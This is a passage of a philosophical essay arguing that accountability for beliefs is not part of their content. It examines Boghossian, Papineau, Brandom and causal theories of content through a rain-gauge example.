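Evidence that people can reflect is not enough to support Toribio's view, because she holds that beliefs people can answer for are a different *kind* of state from other beliefs. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) might seem to support this claim. Its three studies, with 1,843 American adults, found that people do not treat all believing as the same when they think about other minds.

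In one example from Vesga and colleagues, Jane and Jack both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has been reading sociological research and uses the belief to predict what markets will do. Jack's belief is tied to his political identity and shows his friends whose side he is on. Vesga and colleagues call Jane's belief *epistemic*, because its main function is to be accurate, and Jack's *non-epistemic*.

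Vesga and colleagues looked for three signs that people distinguish epistemic from non-epistemic beliefs. People should be more likely to describe an epistemic belief as a matter of probability and a non-epistemic one as all or nothing. They should find it natural to say that Jane decided to think about *whether* a Republican would win, but that Jack decided to believe *that* one would. They should also tend to say that Jane "thinks" a Republican will win and that Jack "believes" it. Participants' answers showed all three signs, even when the researchers kept the content of the belief and the believer's certainty the same. The distinction also affected participants' predictions about believers' values and behaviour.

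Vesga and colleagues treat this as only indirect support for the view that there really are different kinds of belief. People might be tracking a real difference in others' minds, since doing so would help them predict what others will do. But according to the surveys by Cusimano and Goodwin, people overestimate how much control others have over their beliefs, so their views of other minds are not a reliable guide to how those minds work.

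Even if the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic beliefs is real, it differs from Toribio's distinction between mindless and mindful ones. The belief that there are three steps outside the front door is epistemic, since its function is to represent the steps accurately. Jane's belief about the election is also epistemic, but Toribio would call the first belief mindless and the second mindful. Jack's belief is non-epistemic, yet his friends could reasonably tell him to look at the polls. The studies make it more plausible that "belief" covers several kinds of state, but they don't support drawing the line where Toribio does.

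### From a capacity to accountability

Suppose that chimpanzees passed the harder test and stopped relying on a clue whenever a signal showed that it was untrustworthy. If one of them ignored the signal, the researchers would record an irrational choice, because it would differ from the choice a rational chooser would make under their model. In a sense they would be applying a norm, but measuring how far a creature departs from a standard does not settle whether it has to answer for the departure. A chess program's moves can also fall short of the best ones, and nobody is entitled to complain to the program.

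The students in the weak-feedback group also show a gap between test performance and accountability. If accountability depended on how people did in tests like these, most of these students would have lost it for the twelve minutes that the task lasted. Anyone deciding whether to criticise them would want to know what was at stake and how much attention it was reasonable to expect. The word "reasonably" in Toribio's definition brings in these considerations, which the number of correct choices does not measure.

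Schleihauf suggests that what is special about humans may be social. "We give and ask for reasons," she told Scientific American. The conference abstract includes a further experiment that comes close to this kind of exchange. A chimpanzee chose a box and then saw a competitor choose the other one. It could tell whether the competitor had evidence, though not always what the evidence was. The 22 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they themselves did, although this result was much less clear-cut than the others (p = .043). So chimpanzees may take account of what others are in a position to know. But neither animal asked the other for anything, and the one that chose badly did not owe its competitor an explanation.

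Parents do ask children "How do you know?", even three-year-olds who cannot yet give much of an answer. If metacognition depends on teaching, as Carruthers and Williams think, such questions may be part of how children learn to answer them. At that age, the parent is inviting the child to reflect or teaching the child how. Some years later the same question can be a fair criticism, but finding out exactly when children become able to reflect would not tell a parent when the criticism becomes fair.

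## Whether accountability is part of what a belief is

A theory of content can leave accountability to some other theory if accountability is related to beliefs as parking fines are to cars. Only people with cars get parking fines, but a theory of how cars work does not have to explain them. Toribio's second premise rules out this view of accountability, because it holds that accountability makes some beliefs a distinct kind of state. One way to defend the premise is to argue that every belief comes with an "ought", either because it is a belief or because it has content. Another is to argue that nobody could have thoughts with content without being accountable.

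### From belief to content

The recent dispute about whether content is normative began in 1982 with Saul Kripke's discussion of Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Kripke held that if someone means addition by "+", it follows that they *should* answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, not that they *will*. He concluded that what people are disposed to say cannot explain what they mean.

In *The Normativity of Content*, Boghossian (2003) rejects the claim that accountability is part of what it is to mean something by a word. People who mean addition by "+" can choose to give a false answer and still mean addition. He thinks the corresponding claim about thoughts is more plausible, and his argument has two steps.

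The first step in Boghossian's argument is that nobody understands what it is to believe something without understanding that people ought to believe it only if it is true. For example, the belief that the climber George Mallory reached the summit of Everest is correct if and only if he did. Boghossian takes correctness to be a matter of what one ought to do, so people ought to believe that Mallory reached the summit only if he did, whether or not they want to believe the truth.

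He puts this in terms of understanding because a permission can follow from a fact that isn't normative. If Mallory reached the summit, it follows that people are permitted to believe that he did. If that were enough to make a fact normative, facts about mountaineering would be normative. But someone can understand what it is to reach a summit without having any idea of permission.

The second step is about content. People can want something to be so, or merely entertain the thought, and Boghossian finds no "ought" in either case that comes from the content alone. He concludes that content is normative only if people understand it through belief. He finds this plausible for desire. A creature with beliefs but no desires is much easier to imagine than one with desires but no beliefs, because to want something is to believe that it is not already so, or at least to be unsure. But merely entertaining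 a thought does not obviously depend on belief, and Boghossian leaves the second step unfinished.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) gives reasons to doubt that anyone could complete Boghossian's argument. Children seem to acquire the concept of desire before that of belief. Even if the concept of belief came first, people might still grasp what content is without it. The argument would also imply that philosophers who deny that content is normative either do not grasp the concept of content or are using a different one.

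Boghossian adds that naturalists have the most reason to accept the second step. Informational theories try to describe conditions under which a person would believe something if and only if it were true. They could not use desire instead, because people also want things that are not the case. So these theories explain content through belief. But a naturalist can accept this and still identify beliefs by their role in guiding action, without mentioning any "ought". The argument then depends on whether the first step is right.

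### Norms of truth

The simplest norm for belief is that *S ought to believe p if and only if p*, where S is any person and p is anything they might believe. This demands too much, because nobody could believe every truth, including the truth about exactly how many people were inside the city limits of Parma at six o'clock this morning.

Boghossian therefore keeps only half of the norm, that *S ought to believe p only if p*. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this half is too weak. Suppose the last train leaves at 11.15 and a passenger believes it leaves at 11.40. The norm implies that she has no duty to believe this, but not that she ought *not* to believe it. Similarly, if people ought to carry an umbrella only if it is raining, they have no duty to carry one on a dry day, but they do nothing wrong by carrying one.

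Daniel Whiting's solution is to replace "ought" with "may", so that a person *may* believe p if and only if p. Nobody then has to believe every truth, but the passenger is not permitted to believe that the train leaves at 11.40. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, agrees that this norm is coherent and forbids something, but he rejects it. Bykvist and Hattiangadi replied that it is too weak to explain why people ought to follow their evidence. According to Fassio (2011), in *Belief, Correctness and Normativity*, problems with the various formulations led Bykvist and Hattiangadi to argue that no claim about what people ought to believe would work.

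Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object instead that a norm of truth cannot guide anyone in forming a belief. The passenger cannot tell whether she may believe that the train leaves at 11.40 until she has a view about when it leaves, and by then she has already formed the belief. Papineau answers that the norm can guide her indirectly, because if she wants to avoid error, she can adopt rules that help, such as relying only on experts. "Check the date on the timetable" would be another such rule, and it begins to resemble the criticism people actually make.

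But complying with a norm of truth is a poor guide to whether someone is at fault. A passenger who trusts the station's departure board when it is wrong violates Whiting's norm, but it would be harsh to blame her. Alston trusted his colleague Broom's opinion of a job candidate without checking. The opinion was right, so he complied with the norm, but he was still at fault. If the norm applies to every belief, the dog under the tree violates it too, but nobody asks the dog for its reasons. Boghossian thinks that norms about evidence rest on the norm of truth, but he admits that explaining how has proved extremely difficult. Papineau's helpful rules are part of an answer, but they leave open how much checking is enough, which depends on what is at stake and how much effort checking would take.

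### Whether "correct" means more than "true"

Glüer and Wikforss also object to the move from "correct" to "ought". They point out that "correct" can be used only to sort things into two groups. One can sort beliefs this way, much as one can sort keys by whether they fit a lock, without implying that anyone ought to do anything. Fred Dretske likewise denied that an "ought" follows from the mere fact that beliefs can be true or false.

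Gideon Rosen's examples count against the simplest version of this reply. People can dance the mambo correctly or spell a word correctly, but a dance cannot be true. So being correct is not the same as being true, even if correct beliefs are always true. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this does not settle whether people use "correct" normatively when they apply it to beliefs. Someone can spell a word correctly when there was no reason to write it.

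If Dretske is right, something else must explain why it seems that people ought to have true beliefs. His explanation is that they usually need true beliefs to get what they want. The passenger ought to find out when the train leaves because she wants to get home, just as she ought to take a coat if she wants to stay warm. On this account, the "ought" comes from what she wants and doesn't show that belief itself is normative.

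Papineau extends this explanation to moral and aesthetic aims. Doctors have a moral duty to find out which treatments work, but this does not require a special norm for beliefs, just as the duty to drive carefully does not require a special norm for cars. He thinks there is nothing wrong with having a false belief when nothing of value is at stake. In his example, John has a family history of an untreatable cancer. John feels well, assumes he does not have it and never takes the test. He does have it, but knowing this would only make him miserable. Papineau says John has done nothing wrong.

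Many people would still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau agrees, but says it does not follow that John ought to have done anything differently. He compares this to calling a chess move the best one available. If you do not care about winning, and winning would badly upset your opponent, it does not follow that you ought to make the best move.

Joe the logician is a good test of this view, since nothing seems to depend on whether he is right that St. Louis is larger than London. Papineau has to say that Joe reasoned badly but did nothing he ought not to have done. This is less strange than it sounds, because people would say "You should have seen that" to a chess player who blundered in a game nobody cared about, and they would hardly mean that the player had neglected a duty.

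If Papineau is right, people are still accountable for many beliefs, but only because of the purposes and duties that those beliefs affect. In *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau 1999), he grants that a naturalist still has to explain both moral value and claims such as "you ought to tune your car well, if you want it to go fast". But these problems arise everywhere and do not come from a theory of content.

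Papineau imagines people he calls "schmelievers" to show that beliefs do not need a norm of truth. They form states that respond to perception, track the truth and guide action as beliefs do, but their society has no general requirement that these states be true. One of them could read a timetable and go to the station for the 11.40 train. It would be odd to deny that the state that led her there was about a train, whether or not one calls it a belief.

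This makes it plausible that content does not depend on a *general* norm of truth. It does not show that a society could manage without any accountability, because Papineau allows that schmelievers may aim to avoid error where it matters. They might well criticise one another for relying on old timetables.

### Daydreams and stolen bread

Even if Boghossian is right about belief, his opponents can deny that anything follows about content, as Speaks (2009) does in *The Normativity of Content and ‘the Frege Point’*. The "Frege point" is Peter Geach's name for the fact that a sentence can mean the same thing whether or not anyone is asserting it. Similarly, a person can have different attitudes to the same content.

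Speaks, who works in South Bend, Indiana, often daydreams that it is warm and sunny there. It is hard to see how this could be an incorrect daydream to have. Perhaps people ought not to daydream while a visiting speaker is talking, but that applies whatever the daydream is about. If contents were normative in themselves, daydreams would be subject to norms that came from their contents, as beliefs are. Daydreams have the same sort of content as beliefs, since someone whose daydream comes true now believes exactly what they used to daydream.

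The norms for belief vary with content, since it is correct to believe that grass is green and incorrect to believe that it is red. Speaks answers the objection that this makes content normative by comparing belief with theft. It may be permissible to steal bread to feed a starving family, or a car to prevent a catastrophe, so whether stealing is permissible depends on what one steals, but no one concludes from this that bread and cars are normative.

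This reply to Boghossian's second step is convincing, but naturalists still need a theory of what makes a state a *belief* rather than a daydream or a desire, in addition to a theory of content. If people ought not to have false beliefs, whatever property makes a state a belief must entail this "ought". Speaks notes that philosophers have worked much less on what makes a state a belief than on the theory of content.

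A theory of belief would have to explain accountability only if nobody could have a belief without being accountable for it. But Toribio herself thinks that people have many beliefs for which they are not accountable, such as the belief that there are three steps outside the front door.

In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores defends a closer tie between belief and norms, but one that still falls short of accountability. Flores begins with Wilfrid Sellars's idea, which Toribio also appeals to, that calling a state knowledge places it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Flores argues that people use the concept of belief partly to pick out attitudes that they can change by offering evidence. A believer must therefore have the capacity to respond rationally to evidence, even if distraction or wishful thinking sometimes blocks it. But Flores thinks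 that requiring believers to be able to justify their beliefs would be too demanding, and wants the account to cover animals.

### The full rubbish bag

Toribio can accept that most beliefs do not involve accountability, since her claim is only about mindful ones. But the difference between mindful and mindless beliefs is a problem for theories of content only if it is a difference in meaning or content. She argues that it is, using the example of people who say they just don't see that the rubbish bag is full, and so never come to believe that someone needs to take it out.

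Toribio imagines a training programme that teaches these people to notice full bags. She assumes that they could see the bags all along, so she grants that the content of what they represent is "in one sense" the same before and after. The training changes the content's normative status and what she calls its functional poise, which is roughly what the content is ready to lead to in the person's thinking. She concludes that the change belongs to semantics, unless we want to "divorce" content from both.

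But she has already separated them in describing the case. Before and after the training, the person represents the bag as full, and this representation is accurate if and only if the bag is full. If the normative status changes while the representation and its accuracy condition stay the same, then the status is not part of the content in the sense that makes a belief true or false.

Toribio could say that "content" has another sense, which includes the inferences a person draws. The training adds an inference from the bag's being full to someone's needing to take it out, so in this sense the content changes. But she would then have to give up her neutrality about whether content depends on inferences, and it would not help her much. As Boghossian points out, most philosophers who explain content through inferences appeal to the inferences people are *disposed* to make, not the ones they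 ought to make. A disposition to think of the dustbin on seeing a full bag is an ordinary psychological fact, so a naturalist could agree that the training changes the content and still have no norm to explain.

The training also probably does not change the person's normative status in the way Toribio says. People who share a kitchen with someone like this complain *before* the training, because they expect better. By one of her own tests, that expectation is enough for responsibility if it is reasonable. So the person was already answerable for not noticing the bag, and the training mainly gives them the skill others already expected of them.

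Another passage makes the step to semantics harder to defend. Toribio borrows Frege's distinction between grasping a thought and judging it to be true, and associates semantic responsibility with a "hypothetical commitment" to the truth of a belief that a person only entertains. But Boghossian and Speaks find no norms in entertaining a thought. People can ask Joe for a reason because he believes that St. Louis is larger than London, and he would not owe them one if he were only entertaining the thought.

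### Special believers or special beliefs

Michael Williams holds that adult human knowledge is a distinctive kind of knowledge because it involves responsibility, and that to say an adult knows something is to grant them a certain authority on the subject. A reply to Williams, *Human Knowledge/Human Knowers* (2015), accepts that people typically grant this authority, but argues that they may do so because adult humans are a distinctive kind of *being*, one that can have authority about what it knows, and not because their knowledge is of a distinctive kind.

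The same reply works against Toribio. Suppose an adult and a ten-year-old sign identical contracts, and the law holds only the adult to the agreement. The two documents still mean the same thing. Likewise, Joe's beliefs and the dog's may be the same kind of state even though only Joe is accountable for his.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Toribio also distinguishes between beliefs of the same person. Joe is accountable for his belief about St. Louis, but he would not be accountable for a belief about some misleading steps. The contract example can be extended to cover this, since the law may release an adult from a contract because of the circumstances of signing, such as someone hiding its terms. Similarly, nothing about the steps gave anyone a reason to check them more carefully, whereas Joe had just learnt two facts that together ruled out what he said.

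Toribio would answer that mindful beliefs also play a different role in a person's thinking. Some probably do, but this difference does not seem to be what makes people accountable. In her example of the isolated community, whether the villagers are accountable depends on the standard one applies, but their beliefs play the same role in their thinking whichever standard that is.

### Theories that build norms into content

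Robert Brandom would reject the comparison with contracts, because it assumes that the documents have a meaning before anyone is held to them. He explains meaning through the practice of giving and asking for reasons. A passenger who says that the last train leaves at 11.40 undertakes a *commitment* to that claim and to others that follow from it, such as that the train won't have left by 11.30. She has an *entitlement* to her claim if she can defend it against proper challenges. For Brandom, her claim has its content because of what it commits her to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out. If he is right, a theory of content that ignores accountability leaves out what gives claims their content.

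Speaks's example of daydreams counts against Brandom's claim that every state with content is subject to a norm that comes from its content. But it does not refute the view that norms explain content, and Speaks allows that they might explain even the content of daydreams. Brandom can no longer start from the normativity of content as a fact that every theory must explain, so he has to show that his theory explains content better than its rivals do.

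Brandom explains what is correct in terms of what people take to be correct. Since people can be mistaken about this, he has to appeal to further norms, and he accepts that it is "norms all the way down". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether this account is informative and whether it can allow for truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Truths about when a train leaves are presumably of this kind.

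Toribio cannot simply adopt Brandom's theory to support her own premise, because she holds that mindless beliefs are also made up of concepts. On her account, someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines mindlessly believes that one is longer, which requires the concept of length. If a belief could contain concepts only when its holder was accountable for it, there would be no mindless beliefs. Brandom's defenders could say instead that people must be accountable for *some* of their beliefs to have any concepts. This requirement would give theories of content something to explain, but it would apply to mindless and mindful beliefs alike and would not make them different kinds.

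Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, an Oxford thesis completed in 2000, proposes another way to build a norm into content. Greenberg's example is Bruno, who takes the train because he believes that safety is more important than price. A theory of content has to explain why Bruno's thought is about safety and not, say, comfort. Most theories assume what Greenberg calls the *achievement view*, that to have a thought involving a concept is to be disposed to do something associated with the concept, such as make certain inferences or sort things in a certain way. Greenberg prefers the *responsibility view*, that to have such a thought is to be subject to a standard associated with the concept, whether or not one can meet it.

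The responsibility view is attractive because people often think with concepts they only partly understand. Suppose that Bruno keeps judging trains to be safe because their seats are soft. If his concept depended on how he was disposed to sort trains, he might have been thinking about comfort all along and making no mistake. On the responsibility view, he is thinking about safety and getting it wrong. Many philosophers explain such cases by saying that people like Bruno defer to others who understand the concept fully, but Greenberg argues that people can think with concepts that nobody fully understands.

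Garcia Carpintero quotes a related point from Glüer and Wikforss, that an "ought" implies the possibility of violating it. If Joe had to reason correctly about size to have the concept *larger*, failing to do so would suggest that he lacked the concept, not that he had broken a rule. The responsibility view allows him to have the concept and break the rule.

But someone can be subject to a standard without being accountable for failing to meet it. Alston's hopeless student of Locke may be subject to the standard for the concept of knowledge, and so be mistaken when he misapplies the concept, but nobody can fairly blame him for a mistake he cannot correct. Accountability also depends on what others could reasonably expect of him. Greenberg's view would therefore make a norm part of content without making accountability part of it.

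To connect the two, someone would have to show that people are subject to the standards for their concepts *because* others can hold them to account. Brandom's theory is an attempt to show this, but a naturalist who finds a better explanation of content need not accept it. That explanation could leave blame for other theories to explain, but it would still have to allow Joe's belief about St. Louis and the belief about the steps to be false.

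## Testing causal and informational theories of content

A theory of content can serve as a procedure that takes certain facts about a state, such as what causes it, and yields a sentence saying what the state represents. We can then ask whether that sentence is plausible and whether the state could ever be false. We can also apply the procedure to two people who differ in accountability. If the facts it uses are the same for both, it cannot explain the difference.

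### The rain gauge

Suppose someone indoors checks whether it is raining by looking at a rain gauge, a glass tube that drains so quickly that it holds water only while rain is falling. When this person sees water in the tube, or seems to, a certain brain state, R, occurs. R leads them to fetch an umbrella, and we would naturally call it the belief that it is raining.

It rains on 30 of 100 days. R occurs on 27 of the rainy days and 7 of the dry ones. All the reader's mistakes happen when mist on the glass makes it hard to tell an empty tube from a full one.

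| | Rainy days | Rainy days with R | Dry days | Dry days with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear glass | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Misted glass | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* gives the basic formula of a causal theory: a mental symbol expresses a property if it is a law that the property causes the symbol. Suppose rain regularly causes a symbol R, but misted glass on a dry day often causes it too. The formula gives no reason to exclude the mist, so R means "it is raining or the glass is misted". That is true on a dry day with misted glass, so the theory implies that someone who fetches an unneeded umbrella because of R has made no mistake.

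This is the disjunction problem again, with mist in place of Joan's fox. Boghossian points out that the formula also fails when nobody has made an error. One thought can cause another, as when remembering a storm makes someone think of rain, but a thought of rain is not partly about memories of storms. A causal theorist therefore has to pick out one cause from many without using semantic or mental terms.

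### Certainty and training

Dretske started from information, which he defines by probability in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). A signal carries the information that something is so if and only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading makes this certain. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in, but not about another room that happens to be at the same temperature.

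The probability of rain given R is 27/34, or about 0.79. That is well above 0.30, the probability of rain on a day picked at random from the 100. But Dretske's standard requires a probability of 1, so R does not carry the information that it is raining.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that it is raining and 0.91 probable that it is windy, but less than 0.9 probable that it is both. It would then carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information could also disappear along a chain of signals, because each link might reach 0.9 while the chain as a whole did not. And a high probability is not enough for knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you cannot know that the ball you drew is red without looking.

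Patrick Suppes objects in *Probability and Information* that real instruments never meet this standard. Every particle counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there are none, but it would be absurd to deny that physicists get information from their counters. Dretske answers worries of this kind by saying that people always treat some background conditions as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but engineers normally give that possibility a probability of 0 when they work out what the needle shows. He admits that the choice of what may count as fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. Clear glass could hardly count as fixed for our reader, since the glass misted on 20 days out of 100.

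Strictness does not solve the disjunction problem either. It was raining or the glass was misted on all 34 days when R occurred, so the probability of rain or misted glass, given R, is 1. If the connection is lawful, R carries the information that it is raining or the glass is misted, which is the same content that the simple causal theory gave it. Information, like the kind of meaning that smoke has, cannot be false, so a theory that added nothing more would leave no room for misrepresentation, as Cohen observes in *Information and Content*.

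Dretske therefore holds that a state's content is fixed only by its occurrences during a learning period when the signals are good enough. Suppose a teacher wiped the glass every morning while the reader was learning to use the gauge. R then occurred only when it was raining, and so came to mean that it is raining. The 100 days begin after the lessons end. When mist triggers R on a dry day, R still means that it is raining, so it is false.

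Jerry Fodor, the best-known critic of this proposal, points out that R would also have occurred if the glass had misted on the last day of the lessons. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one could equally well say that the reader had learnt to detect rain or misted glass. A naturalistic theory cannot reply that the teacher was trying to teach the reader about rain, because the teacher's intentions have contents of their own.

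Cohen lists further difficulties. Learning may have no definite end, and innate states have no learning period. Cohen also reports Barry Loewer's example of a child who learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. The child can still mean aardvarks by the word, although every use during the lessons carried information about pictures. To answer Fodor, Dretske needs some fact about the lessons, other than what the teacher wanted, that makes rain the right answer and mist the wrong one. In his later work he looked for this fact in the functions that states acquire through learning.

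### Causes that depend on other causes

Fodor's own theory does without a learning period. Mist causes R only because it looks like water in the tube, which the reader takes as a sign of rain. If rain stopped causing R, perhaps because the reader lost interest in the weather, mist would stop causing it too. But if mist stopped causing R, perhaps because the reader had started wiping the glass, rain would still cause it. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*. In the version that Cohen sets out, a mental symbol has a property as its content if three conditions hold:

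- it is a law that things with the property cause the symbol;
- such things have actually caused it on some occasions;
- if anything else causes the symbol, it does so only because things with the property do, and not the other way round.

On this theory, R seems to mean that it is raining, so R is false on a dry day with misted glass. None of the conditions refers to teachers or intentions.

But the gauge also shows what is wrong with the theory. Rain causes R only by putting water in the tube, so if water in the tube no longer caused R, rain would not cause it either. If someone put a lid on the gauge, rain would stop causing R, but water already in the tube could still cause it. By Fodor's test, R therefore means there is water in the tube. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same difficulty with dogs, which cause thoughts of dogs only through images on the retina, sounds in the ear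 and so on.

Fodor replies, in a passage Boghossian quotes, that almost any glimpse or smell can make someone think of a cow if they know enough about cows, so there is no definite list of intermediate causes for the thought to be about. This is a fair answer for people who can also hear rain on the roof or feel it on their faces, but it is weaker for someone who relies entirely on a rain gauge, because the gauge's reading is then a definite intermediate cause.

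Another problem concerns causes that nobody could tell apart. Boghossian imagines a liquid, ABC, that differs chemically from water but behaves differently only in gravitational fields too strong for anyone to survive. If traces of ABC had always been in our lakes and rivers, it would sometimes have caused thoughts of water. We would still want to say that "water" means H2O and that ABC is an impurity. But a person could never reach circumstances in which water caused these thoughts and ABC could not. Fodor's second condition excludes ABC if it exists only on Pluto, but not if it is in the local water.

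Boghossian's more general objection starts from the fact that, given suitable background beliefs, almost anything can cause almost any belief. Suppose you see a currawong, a bird that looks rather like a magpie, in Australia. If you believe that there are no currawongs there, you may conclude that it is a magpie. To describe conditions in which only magpies cause thoughts of magpies, a theorist would have to exclude all the beliefs that might interfere, and it is hard to see how to do that without saying what those beliefs are about. Cohen raises the same problem for the "other things being equal" clauses in Fodor's laws.

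Fodor's partial defence is that he offers only sufficient conditions. He wants to show how a physical state *could* have content, and does not claim that human thoughts get theirs in this way. That is a respectable aim when answering someone who doubts that naturalism about content is possible at all. But the theory could then succeed without explaining what any actual gauge-reader believes.

### Raised probability

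A less demanding approach counts R as informative because it makes rain more probable. One common measure divides the probability of rain given R by the probability of rain on any day, and takes the logarithm to base 2. For our reader this is log2(0.79/0.30), or about 1.4 bits. One bit means the probability doubles, so R somewhat more than doubles it.

R also raises the probability of other things, so a theory needs a rule for choosing among them. An obvious rule is to choose whatever R carries the most bits about. The figures for the rain gauge give this ranking:

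| Candidate content | Days when it was true | Of these, days with R | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glass is misted | 20 | 14 (70%) | 1.04 |
| It is raining or the glass is misted | 40 | 34 (85%) | 1.32 |
| It is raining | 30 | 27 (90%) | 1.40 |
| It is raining and the glass is clear | 20 | 20 (100%) | 1.56 |

Rain ranks above the disjunction that defeated the simple causal theory, but "it is raining and the glass is clear" ranks above rain. If that were the content of R, the reader would have been wrong on the seven rainy days when R occurred and the glass was misted, though the reader seems to have been right on those days. Theories that appeal to normal conditions face a similar objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey: even if only dogs cause a state in good light, the state might mean "dog in good light".

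Ranking candidates by bits always gives the same order as ranking them by the percentages in the table. This makes the rule very similar to Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory of 1999, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. Rupert holds that a mental term refers to the kind of thing that causes it in the highest proportion of the thinker's encounters with that kind. But he restricts the theory to terms for natural kinds, such as dogs or water. Rain with clear glass is surely not a natural kind, but rain perhaps is, and if so, R means that it is raining under the restricted theory.

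Under this restriction, a thought about a timetable would need some other theory. Some odd results also remain. A small child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig. If such questions form a natural kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls plausible, the theory would imply that the child's thought is about the question.

### A child and an adult

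Suppose two readers both have exactly these figures and were both taught with clear glass. One is a small child, and the other is an adult who knows that misted glass misleads but habitually glances at the gauge without checking it. One dry day the glass mists over, R occurs in both readers, and both announce that it is raining.

It is fair to criticize the adult for not wiping the glass, but it would be silly to criticize the child, who has no idea that mist matters. On Toribio's definition, the adult's belief is mindful and the child's is mindless, because both readers are functioning properly but only the adult could reasonably have been expected to meet an intellectual obligation.

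None of the theories distinguishes between the child and the adult. On the simple causal theory, and by Dretske's strict standard without a learning period, R means that it is raining or the glass is misted, so both readers are right. If the lessons fixed the content of R, both are wrong about the rain, as they are on Rupert's theory. On Fodor's theory, both are wrong either about the rain or about the water in the tube. The theories treat the two readers alike because they use facts about what causes R, how often it does so and what happened during the lessons, and these facts are the same for both.

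The adult we criticise knows about mist but fails to use this knowledge, and her record can easily be as bad as a child's. One might object that the example is rigged, because an adult who knew about mist would surely use this knowledge, and R would then seldom occur in her when the glass was misted. Many adults would use it, but they would not be to blame.

Dretske's definition does allow for differences in what people know. In his example, you learn that an opponent's knight is not on a certain square of a chessboard. If you already know that it can only be on that square or one other, you can work out where it is, but someone without that knowledge could not. Similarly, if a reader of the gauge knows that the glass is clear, R makes rain certain, since it rained on all 20 days when R occurred with clear glass. If the reader knows that the glass is misted, R doesn't change the probability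 of rain, since it rained on half of all misted days and on half of the misted days when R occurred.

So Dretske can say exactly what the adult would have gained by looking at the glass. But she did not look, and her general knowledge that mist misleads leaves the probability of rain given R at 0.79, the same as for the child. These figures don't settle whether she *ought* to have looked, because the same probability of 0.79 is high enough for deciding to take an umbrella and perhaps too low for cancelling an outdoor wedding.

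The theories also struggle to explain culpability because of how they treat background beliefs. To determine what R is about, a causal theorist tries to set aside the influence of the reader's other beliefs, which Boghossian thinks is impossible. But the adult is to blame partly because of one of those beliefs, that misted glass misleads. The more fully the theorist isolates the link between rain and R, the less the resulting account of content helps explain why the adult is at fault.

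### When explaining truth and falsity is enough

A causal theorist can answer that a theory of content has to explain what makes beliefs true or false, but does not have to explain blame. Supporters and critics have usually judged these theories by that standard. Cohen requires an informational theory to use only naturalistic terms, distinguish contents that always go together, and allow for misrepresentation, but does not require it to explain accountability. Dretske even wanted an account on which a frog or his dog could know things without being able to justify them.

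On this view, treating the child and the adult alike is a merit of the theories. Both made the same mistake: they thought it was raining. If knowing about mist had given the adult's state a different content, she would not have been wrong about the same thing as the child, and we would need a separate explanation of why both fetched umbrellas. The criticism of the adult also assumes that she believed it was raining.

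This defence works only for a theory that identifies errors correctly. The simple causal theory cannot use it, and neither can Dretske's strict standard on its own, because both make R true on the dry day. The adult might still have been careless, as Alston was when he trusted Broom without checking. But nobody could tell her that she got the weather wrong because she didn't wipe the glass, since on these theories she made no mistake about the weather.

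The defence also requires that accountability not be part of what gives R its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes norms that determine content from norms that result from it. If the adult ought to check the glass because she already has a belief about the rain, a causal theorist can explain the belief without explaining the "ought". The defence fails if Brandom is right that norms determine content, but the difference between the child and the adult does not show that he is right.

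Finally, the defence works only for a theory of content. Dretske was also trying to explain knowledge and belief, and thought that people differ from voltmeters in the sophisticated ways they process and use information. Those ways of using information are a promising place to look for the difference between the adult and the child. But a theorist who claims to have explained human belief completely cannot dismiss the adult's culpability as irrelevant.

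### Choosing the right sentence

A theory of content must match each state with the right sentence, even if it only has to explain truth and falsity. Michael Antony argues in *How to Argue Against (Some) Theories of Content* (2006) that causal theories fail to do this, as do teleological theories and some theories that explain content through a state's role in thinking.

Antony starts from the practice, among scientists and others, of describing inner states by attaching sentences to them, as when we say that R represents *that it is raining*. Deciding which sentences are the right ones to attach is, he says, a normative problem. He argues that an account that describes and explains the practice will lead to an empirical solution, and that cognitive scientists will accept it. Causal theories also imply answers to this problem. According to Antony, these answers are inconsistent with the one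 cognitive science will produce, so the theories are false.

The rain gauge illustrates how such a conflict might arise. A psychologist explaining why the reader fetches an umbrella might say that R represents that it is raining. A colleague studying how the reader's visual system copes with mist might instead say that R represents water in the tube. If both descriptions are right for their purposes, a theory on which R's causes give it a single content, whatever the purpose, would conflict with the practice.

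A causal theorist can question whether the practice has this authority. Scientists might choose sentences badly, so describing how they choose doesn't show that they choose correctly. Antony's prediction that cognitive scientists will accept the solution doesn't help, because scientists sometimes accept falsehoods. The theorist could also deny that the practice itself makes a sentence the right one. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander discusses a family of views on which, roughly, content depends partly on the purposes of those who ascribe it. She doubts that this is a real alternative to dualism, naturalism or the denial that there is any content, and thinks that under pressure it threatens to turn into one of them. Antony could reply that the practice need not create content for his argument to work. But it must be a better guide to content than the causal theories are, and their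 defenders will dispute that.

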